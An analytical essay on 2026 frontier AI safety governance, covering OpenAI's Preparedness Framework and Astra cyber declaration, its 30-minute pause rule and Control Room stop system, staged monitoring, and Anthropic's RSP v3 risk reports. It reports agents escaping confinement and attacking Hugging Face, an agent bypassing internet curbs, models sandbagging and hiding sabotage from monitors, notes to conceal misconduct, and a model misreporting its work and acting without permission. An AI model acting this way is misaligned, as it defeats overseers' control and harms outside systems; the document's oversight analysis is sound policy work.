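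### High before release, Critical during development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI must protect such a model against theft while developing it and have safeguards against misuse before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

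A model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold on day 0, a test reveals this on day 30, the safeguards are ready on day 50, and the company releases the model on day 60. If the threshold requires safeguards only at release, the company has kept its promise with ten days to spare. If it requires them during development, the company was in breach for 50 days, including 30 before anyone knew. To comply, it would have had to build the safeguards before the crossing.

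OpenAI recognised this in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which required mitigations for Critical risk "by the time we reach that risk level". A forecast was enough to trigger the rule. In a worked example, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach Critical cyber risk within six months, so OpenAI stops training it until the mitigations are in place.

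The 2025 version still requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but does not specify them. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has written a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### From a compute interval to a chosen checkpoint

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. If effective compute grows 11.8x to 35x a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, it doubles every 2.3 to 3.4 months, which is half as long as Anthropic's fourfold interval. OpenAI's staff would also send monthly reports with forecasts to the company's leadership and board, and hold a safety drill at least once a year.

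The 2025 version has no such interval. OpenAI tests models before deploying them, including some agents that only its own staff will use, and retests them if the conditions of their use change significantly. During development, it selects "an appropriate checkpoint" for testing if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts are too low, OpenAI does not have to test for Critical until deployment. The company also gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

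OpenAI had a good reason to move away from a compute interval. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. But it did not replace the interval with any other maximum gap between tests. Testing before release is enough for safeguards required at release, though it may come too late for Critical.

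The High level could have served as an early warning. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About six months later, it suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could have published a Critical standard in that time, but the framework was still the April 2025 version when the suspicion arose.

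### From first doubt to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | 0 |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | 21 |
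| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | 27 |

OpenAI acted quickly on the first results. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), says the company reached its conclusion the night before publication, based on tests over "the past few days" and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes this conclusion as a preliminary assessment. If OpenAI had waited for the formal finding before restricting work on the model, the restrictions would have started 25 days later.

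The announcement doesn't give the date of the last test that Astra passed, if there was one. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the detection delay, or how long Astra had been above the threshold without the required safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the two-week pause followed the July breach of Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The pause was not a response to the Astra finding. It applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause seems to have ended by the time OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced it on 18 August. If so, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra.

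On 28 August, four days before declaring the current version of Astra Critical, OpenAI restarted the run for future versions, its largest effort to improve the model. OpenAI was already applying its strictest security requirements to Astra, so the declaration may have changed little in practice.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI based the declaration on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model may have seen known flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control of the program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. In the process, it found and used two flaws that nobody had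 reported.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few targets in detail. It also did not say how much the experts helped. It had to judge whether success on these targets would carry over to others, as Google did when it placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its critical level.

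The definition had also become easier to meet. Under the first condition in the 2023 version, a Critical model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". In the 2025 version, many hardened systems are enough. The second condition, which a model could meet instead, has barely changed. Astra might not have met the older first condition, so in this respect the 2025 revision led to an earlier alarm.

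### Planned steps and improvised ones

OpenAI's published rules called for some of what it did in August. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Restricting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users also fits the framework, which lists access for trusted users as a possible safeguard.

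Other steps were new. The framework has no rule for deciding which work on a model may continue and which must stop, and it does not mention a two-week pause. The detailed requirements for isolating Astra from the internet and other systems came after the Hugging Face breach, as did a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says it was still defining and introducing these requirements in the weeks before 18 August.

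The partial pause is the hardest step to reconcile with the framework. The framework's instruction to halt development until a Critical standard exists, read literally, would have stopped all development of Astra once it reached the Critical level. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were paused, but some training continued because it met the new requirements.

OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that by 1 September it had specified the necessary safeguards. The first point is weak if the model had crossed the Critical threshold, because the duty depends on what the model can do. The second point is hard to check. *Path to Astra* describes measures for two broad aims, preventing attackers from using the model and containing harmful actions by the model itself, but it does not state how well those measures must work before development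 may continue.

OpenAI also did not disclose who made these decisions. Its August and September posts use "we" throughout. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group can handle an urgent case on a fast track, but leadership can also act without the group. OpenAI did not say whether the group had met or what it had recommended.

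### What allowed training to resume

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would hold its largest run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning it behaved as its developers intended. Ten days later it restarted the run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish a pass mark for the requirements or a separate report on the decision.

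The test results that OpenAI released on 1 September give some idea of the evidence. In one simulation, a model had to solve very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

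On 9 September, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that the absence of observed failures in the model's own behaviour does not establish that it is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise when someone is testing them. The results also concerned the current Astra, while the restarted run was meant to produce a more capable successor.

OpenAI relied on alignment, security and monitoring as its three safeguards, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when its testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI had not found the model doing this unprompted to any comparable extent. A model that can hide its ability could make the next capability test less reliable, which would give OpenAI less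 warning of another crossing.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent evaded its internet restrictions during a training task. Isolation from the internet had been one of the August requirements, so the evidence for resuming training was weaker than it had seemed.

### Outside testing

When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Its declaration on 1 September cited no findings from them on whether Astra was Critical. The system card includes tests with Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, of whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack the model. These tests matter for safe use but provide little evidence of which capability level Astra has reached.

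On 16 November, 80 days after the August restart, OpenAI announced a more direct check on training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It is unclear whether that is the run restarted in August.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is narrow. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to staff matters because the published documents leave out who approved the restart and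 what they considered sufficient.

### The case for stopping only part of the work

OpenAI matched the restriction to the danger of each task. A training run that can execute code and reach the internet is riskier than one in a sealed environment, so it makes sense to stop the first and let the second continue. The company also needs to run Astra to study how it behaves and to test its safeguards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. Its 2023 framework had explicitly allowed work to continue at Critical if it made the model safer, but the 2025 instruction to halt has no such exception.

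The pause on each task had no set end date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, for "as long as it takes" (quoted in Business Today). With a fixed deadline, work could resume before the safeguards were ready. An open-ended pause avoids this, but only if the requirements stay the same while people wait to resume.

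The approach also delayed important research, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the company also had to prepare for similar models from other developers. A complete halt would make that harder, though the same argument could justify continuing at almost any level of risk.

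The work that continues during a partial pause may make the model more capable, and stopping some tasks does not prevent someone from stealing the existing model. OpenAI was still strengthening the encryption and protection of Astra's weights when it announced the possible crossing.

### Rewriting the rules while applying them

On 18 August, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and The Free Press Journal both described this as a rewrite, and the latter noted that much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI presented the change as both a response to the breach and part of a wider tightening of its standards.

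The old framework clearly needed more detail. It had no Critical standard, and before the summer OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Adding protections before the new document was complete was better than waiting for it. But in the same month, the company was writing the requirements, deciding whether it met them and preparing to release the model. Outsiders had no earlier standard to check the result against.

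Critics had seen this weakness before Astra. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not say how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compared what the framework permits with what it claims, and concluded that AI risks require stronger governance than industry self-regulation. Astra supports part of this criticism. OpenAI did restrict its work, to its own disadvantage, but the framework did not determine how much work had to stop or when it could resume.

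OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

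OpenAI has since proposed common limits for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. The check would come before the crossing, as it must for a requirement that applies during development. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

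The proposed measure combines perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company that relied too heavily on it could therefore let a model pass a limit without noticing.

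## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and the power to stop a model at once

When an AI agent starts breaking into another company's computers, its developer may have only hours to stop it, which may be too little time for a committee to meet. OpenAI has therefore authorised certain staff and software in advance to stop a model without asking anyone, which is called pre-authorised action. A complete plan for it specifies what triggers the action, who or what may act, which step they may take, how quickly they must take it, and who may reverse it. If the plan omits any of these, staff have to work it out during the emergency.

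OpenAI had two such emergencies in 2026. In July and again in September, its agents left the environments the company had confined them to. OpenAI wrote a rule for stopping agents after the July incident, and the September incident tested that rule.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI published the rule on 18 August. Its monitoring software raises a top-priority alert when it finds that an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, and the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

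Doubt therefore leads to a pause, as it led to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but the pause comes within half an hour. The teams do not need a decision from the chief executive, which is a large change from the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI's leadership makes decisions about safeguards.

In its August post, OpenAI does not name anyone who may lift a pause. A month earlier, it had described a monitor for an internal model that works on long tasks. The monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This means false alarms cause little disruption, but the person who decides is also the one waiting for the work. After a security breach, it would be safer for someone outside the project to decide.

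### What each kind of stop leaves running

A developer can stop a single run, cut a model's network access, restrict its users or withdraw the model. OpenAI built a central system for stopping runs, which it announced on 9 November in *Control Room*. The system halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room cuts off a job's access to models. Each research job that uses an agent gets an ID linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the ID with Control Room. Once someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses further requests. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

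OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs, and a stop that relied on that code might fail. If Control Room breaks down, the system blocks all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

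ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) points out that a job's own code keeps running after the model is stopped. The job gets no more output from the model, but a program the agent had already started could presumably carry on. Staff may therefore also have to cut the job's network access.

Cutting network access without stopping the job leaves the model working but unable to reach outside systems, though it might still damage internal ones. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

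Restricting access to a model keeps it running for some users, while withdrawing it cuts off everyone, including customers who have built products on it. Control Room covers only research, and Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down public models.

If one agent misbehaves because of a fault in its environment, stopping that agent's job may be enough. But if a model may have crossed a capability threshold, every job that uses it carries a similar risk, so the company has to restrict the model itself, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

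### July and September as tests of speed

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that an independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

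OpenAI was also slow to notice less serious incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that an internal model used exposed access keys on 15 May and that the company discovered this ten days later. On 18 July, a model from the Astra family wrote unrelated instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found the instructions on 9 August.

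OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded activity to test whether its new monitoring would have caught them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken 30 minutes to decide and Control Room had needed 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped over 29 hours before the breach.

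That is a large margin, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring after July, when it already knew what this incident looked like. NDTV Profit cautions that the replay does not show that every similar incident would be detected in time. The replay also did not test whether staff would have believed the alert and acted on it.

On 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours before someone shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Almost nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after the review began. The alert probably had top priority, because the model had reached the internet from an isolated environment. If so, the 30-minute rule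 should have ended the run about two hours sooner.

OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that the problem was not serious because the run had not stopped automatically. An automatic stop can slow people down unless they know they must act when it fails.

| Case | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time from alert to stop |
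|---|---|---|
| Internal model, 15 May | 10 days | Not applicable |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 9 days from the start of the attack | Not applicable |
| Astra-family model, 18 July | 22 days | Not applicable |
| July activity, replayed under new monitoring | About 30 minutes | Not tested |
| Training run, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Control Room | Does not detect incidents | 35 seconds from the order |

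Control Room would shorten only the last step. If staff again hesitated for two and a half hours, the run would still last that long, plus 35 seconds. The Insider reports that the monitor can now order a stop itself. That probably matters more, because it removes the hesitation in cases where OpenAI trusts the software to decide.

The figures for the replay, the September alert and the stop control are OpenAI's own, and outsiders have not tested them. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room under different operating conditions. METR's planned assessment may provide some outside checking. ITPro reports that Apollo Research also plans an assessment, in which it will see records of interventions and judge whether the safeguards would catch a model working secretly against its developers' intentions.

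### When behaviour should prompt an evaluation

Monitoring records what a model does, while a capability evaluation measures what it can do when testers try to get its best performance. Monitoring can find less bad behaviour in a more capable model. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found agents writing notes telling themselves to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, was 0.27%. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have hidden more from the monitors.

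The absence of alerts is poor evidence that a model is below a threshold, because the model may have an ability it has had no occasion to use. A successful attack is much stronger evidence that a model is above one. Agents that break into a real company's systems have shown they can get past real defences, whatever they scored on their last test.

A company should bring its next evaluation forward when a model does something the last evaluation suggested it could not do, or starts working under conditions the tests did not cover, such as for days at a time or in a group of hundreds. Signs that a model has concealed its ability are also a good reason, since they cast doubt on the earlier score.

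Other bad behaviour calls for a different response. A model that falsely claims to have finished a task may be no better at hacking than before, so a new hacking test would add little. Its developer should examine how it was rewarded in training and whether monitoring catches the false claims.

OpenAI had already changed its tests once in response to a model's behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company let some staff use an unreleased model on long tasks. Monitoring found failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations from the failures and improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access. The new evaluations dealt with behaviour, but the same steps would suit an unexpected capability.

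### False alarms and hidden behaviour

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Simple classifiers first screen a model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. They raise many false alarms, but a monitor that raised none would probably miss many real incidents. The flagged activity, along with a random 5% of the rest, goes to another AI model, which reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent then studies the remaining cases before the system alerts a person. Frontier training runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

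Even good filters produce mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 sessions a day and one is a real breach. If its filters catch the breach but also flag one harmless session in 10,000, staff get about ten false alarms for each real one.

Pausing is still worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the harm from a needless pause and H is the harm from a breach that nobody stops. If a breach does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, that threshold is about 1%, and staff should pause for all eleven alarms. This supports OpenAI's decision to require proof that an alarm is false before work continues.

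But with ten needless pauses a day, staff would also come to expect false alarms, and a tired team may find "conclusive" reasons to dismiss a real one. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether staff can keep following the 30-minute rule.

Outside the company, OpenAI relies more on users to review what its monitor flags. For some public uses of its most capable models, the monitor can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, but it does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Alerting the user helps when an agent strays from the user's wishes, but it does not stop a user who wanted the harmful action, so OpenAI needs its separate safeguards against misuse.

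Monitoring can also teach a model to leave its misconduct out of its reasoning, if training reduces the reward whenever the reasoning reveals it. OpenAI has seen this happen, so it leaves the reward unchanged when one of its misalignment monitors flags a training sample. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for taking the long-task model offline but rejects monitoring as a lasting solution, arguing that monitors will eventually miss something serious if models keep trying to get around restrictions and get better at it.

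### The September halt

After stopping the affected run in September, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap the agent had used and carry out further simulated attacks on its own system.

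The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the first run, so some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

As in August, the restart depended on conditions rather than a date. Both conditions concerned the environment, and neither required a new test of what the models could do. An early capability evaluation would have been reasonable, because an agent that finds an unexpected way out has shown some skill relevant to cybersecurity. OpenAI did permanently stop training the model involved. The reward signal had already penalised the behaviour, but OpenAI judged that this was not enough.

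Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company later said the pause had hurt it competitively and called for common standards so that careful developers do not lose ground to faster ones. Monitoring is also a continuing expense, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computation it monitors. Both give a company a reason to decide that its conditions have been met. Outside assessors could have checked that decision, but OpenAI did not name the first four for its new programme until November.

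### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the halt, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the cancellation was a separate case and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it had also become more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. This behaviour was enough to prevent the model's release, although neither finding meant that it had crossed a capability threshold.

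This stop was also much easier than the one on 20 September. The public did not yet have the model, so OpenAI could take its time and had no customers to cut off. It hopes to train future models from the same base, so it gave up a release but kept most of the underlying work.

### Who may order a stop

OpenAI staff below the top leadership can stop a run. Under the August rule, the teams that receive the alert are responsible for doing so, and Control Room accepts orders from a person or a monitoring system. Starting a run takes more authority. Under OpenAI's September safety-case proposals, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve training.

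It makes sense for stopping to be easier than starting, because a mistaken start could do irreversible harm, while a mistaken stop may waste a few hours of work. thezvi would go further and also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that OpenAI's board already has a four-person safety committee that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever done so. Such a committee can review a planned release but cannot monitor a training run overnight.

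For that, OpenAI depends on whoever responds to an alert, and they need to know exactly what they may do. The August post says they are "expected to pause the activity", but not what happens to someone who stops an expensive run because of a false alarm. It also gives no instruction for what happened in September, when the software should have stopped the run and did not. If a rule had required the first person who reviewed the alert to then stop the run by hand, it would have been stopped within minutes.

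## Anthropic's 2026 policy: periodic risk reports and a waiting period

In 2026, Anthropic introduced rules that take effect at set times, whereas OpenAI's rules for stopping an agent take effect after an alarm. Anthropic promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every few months, and in November it announced that it would keep each new frontier model out of certain research for two weeks after training. Such rules can apply before anyone has noticed that a model has crossed a capability threshold. How much they protect depends on what the company has to do at those times.

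### Reports every three to six months

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had amended it four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no testing schedule like those in earlier versions. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model it covers, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It also explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk.

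A risk report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had no coverage date, so a report had to include every model that was public at publication. Anthropic added the 30-day allowance in July so that staff would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice.

The report must cover every public model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment and automated research that greatly speeds up AI progress. High-stakes misalignment means that a model with access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how Anthropic trains its successors. The report must always include an internal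 model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above.

The February version of the internal rule covered all the thresholds in the policy, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July, Anthropic had narrowed it to misalignment and automated research. An internal model that became much better at helping to design a pathogen would therefore not need a separate analysis until its release. That is reasonable if the main danger comes from outside users, but less so if someone steals the model before then.

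### From internal use to publication

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 31 January with a coverage date of 1 January. Its staff start using a new model internally on 2 January, one day too late for the report to cover it.

| Event | Date in the example | Limit in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model | 2 January | None |
| Anthropic publishes a report without it | 31 January | At most 30 days after the coverage date |
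| Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier | 15 March | None |
| Anthropic publishes a separate analysis | 14 April | 30 days after the determination |
| Anthropic publishes the next Risk Report | 31 July | Six months after the last report |

The public reads about the model's risks 102 days after staff began using it. The policy limits only the last 30 of those days, which is the usual weakness of deadlines that start at a determination. If the determination had taken until 1 June, the analysis would have been due on 1 July, 180 days after staff began using the model. If Anthropic never made the determination, both documents could omit the model until its release, unless the company used it for large-scale autonomous research.

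These deadlines also apply to publishing an analysis, not to installing safeguards. Anthropic could meet every deadline in the example and still be using the model in July with the same protections as in January. It does promise to follow the practices a Risk Report describes, or to report the changes later.

In the July report, Anthropic would also have to explain how it decided in January to use the model, and whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This review would come 210 days after the decision, too late to prevent any harm the model did in the meantime. But staff who know they will have to defend a decision in public may make it more carefully, and finding a mistake may change how they handle the next model.

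Outside review can come late too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it sends them the report within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive more than a month after the company has approved the report. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. It must commission an outside review only if the Trust asks, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk.

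### What replaced the duty to pause

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had to pause if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. Version 3 separates what the company promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain its level 3 protections and publish its Risk Reports. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals. The stronger measures, such as security against attackers with the resources of a state, are now recommendations to the industry.

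The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

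The most likely situation falls between these two. If Anthropic has one careful competitor and one careless one, both close behind, neither duty applies. The company could still choose to pause. Anthropic said in April that it had always been free to pause under version 3 and had reworded the policy to make this clearer.

A model counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. For example, if effective compute normally grew 9x in a year, twice the rate would mean about 81x.

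Anthropic may be close to meeting that second condition. METR studied the company from the inside and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. The threshold concerns overall capability, which METR did not measure, and the range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic again has to judge an ambiguous result, and finding that it had crossed the threshold would trigger its duties to delay.

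### The argument for acting together

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one company pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepts that this situation had not arisen when it wrote the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

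*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most balanced assessment. They first reacted badly to the removal of the pause because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the public that Anthropic took those risks seriously, in a way that publishing a report to acknowledge a high risk and defend the release would not.

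Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy as they studied the details. The old promise had never been unconditional, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare a crossing, since doing so could force it to pause. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one the company would not follow. They thought the risk reports made up for part of the loss, especially because the reports cover internal models.

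Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggested binding promises that would put little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before deploying very capable models. They also argued that a company that sees collective action as the central problem should press harder for regulation.

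The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic proposed a law in June that would require risk reports at least every six months and give the government authority to block risky models. In October, a weaker draft that the company had shown to Congress became public. Tech Trenches reports that this draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

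thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays harsher complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin objects that version 3 abandons any promise to slow down or stop unilaterally, and that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing costly decisions the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model. His examples show that Anthropic sometimes holds back when no rule requires it to, but outsiders can't tell from them when it will do so again.

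thezvi values the Risk Reports because they often reveal facts that embarrass the companies that publish them. He doubts that a law could make a less willing company write an equally candid one. That is a fair worry about any duty to publish. It is easy to check that a report came out on time, and much harder to check that it contains what the company knows.

### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two measures that change what Anthropic does with its models as well as what it publishes. Both respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might soon be able to.

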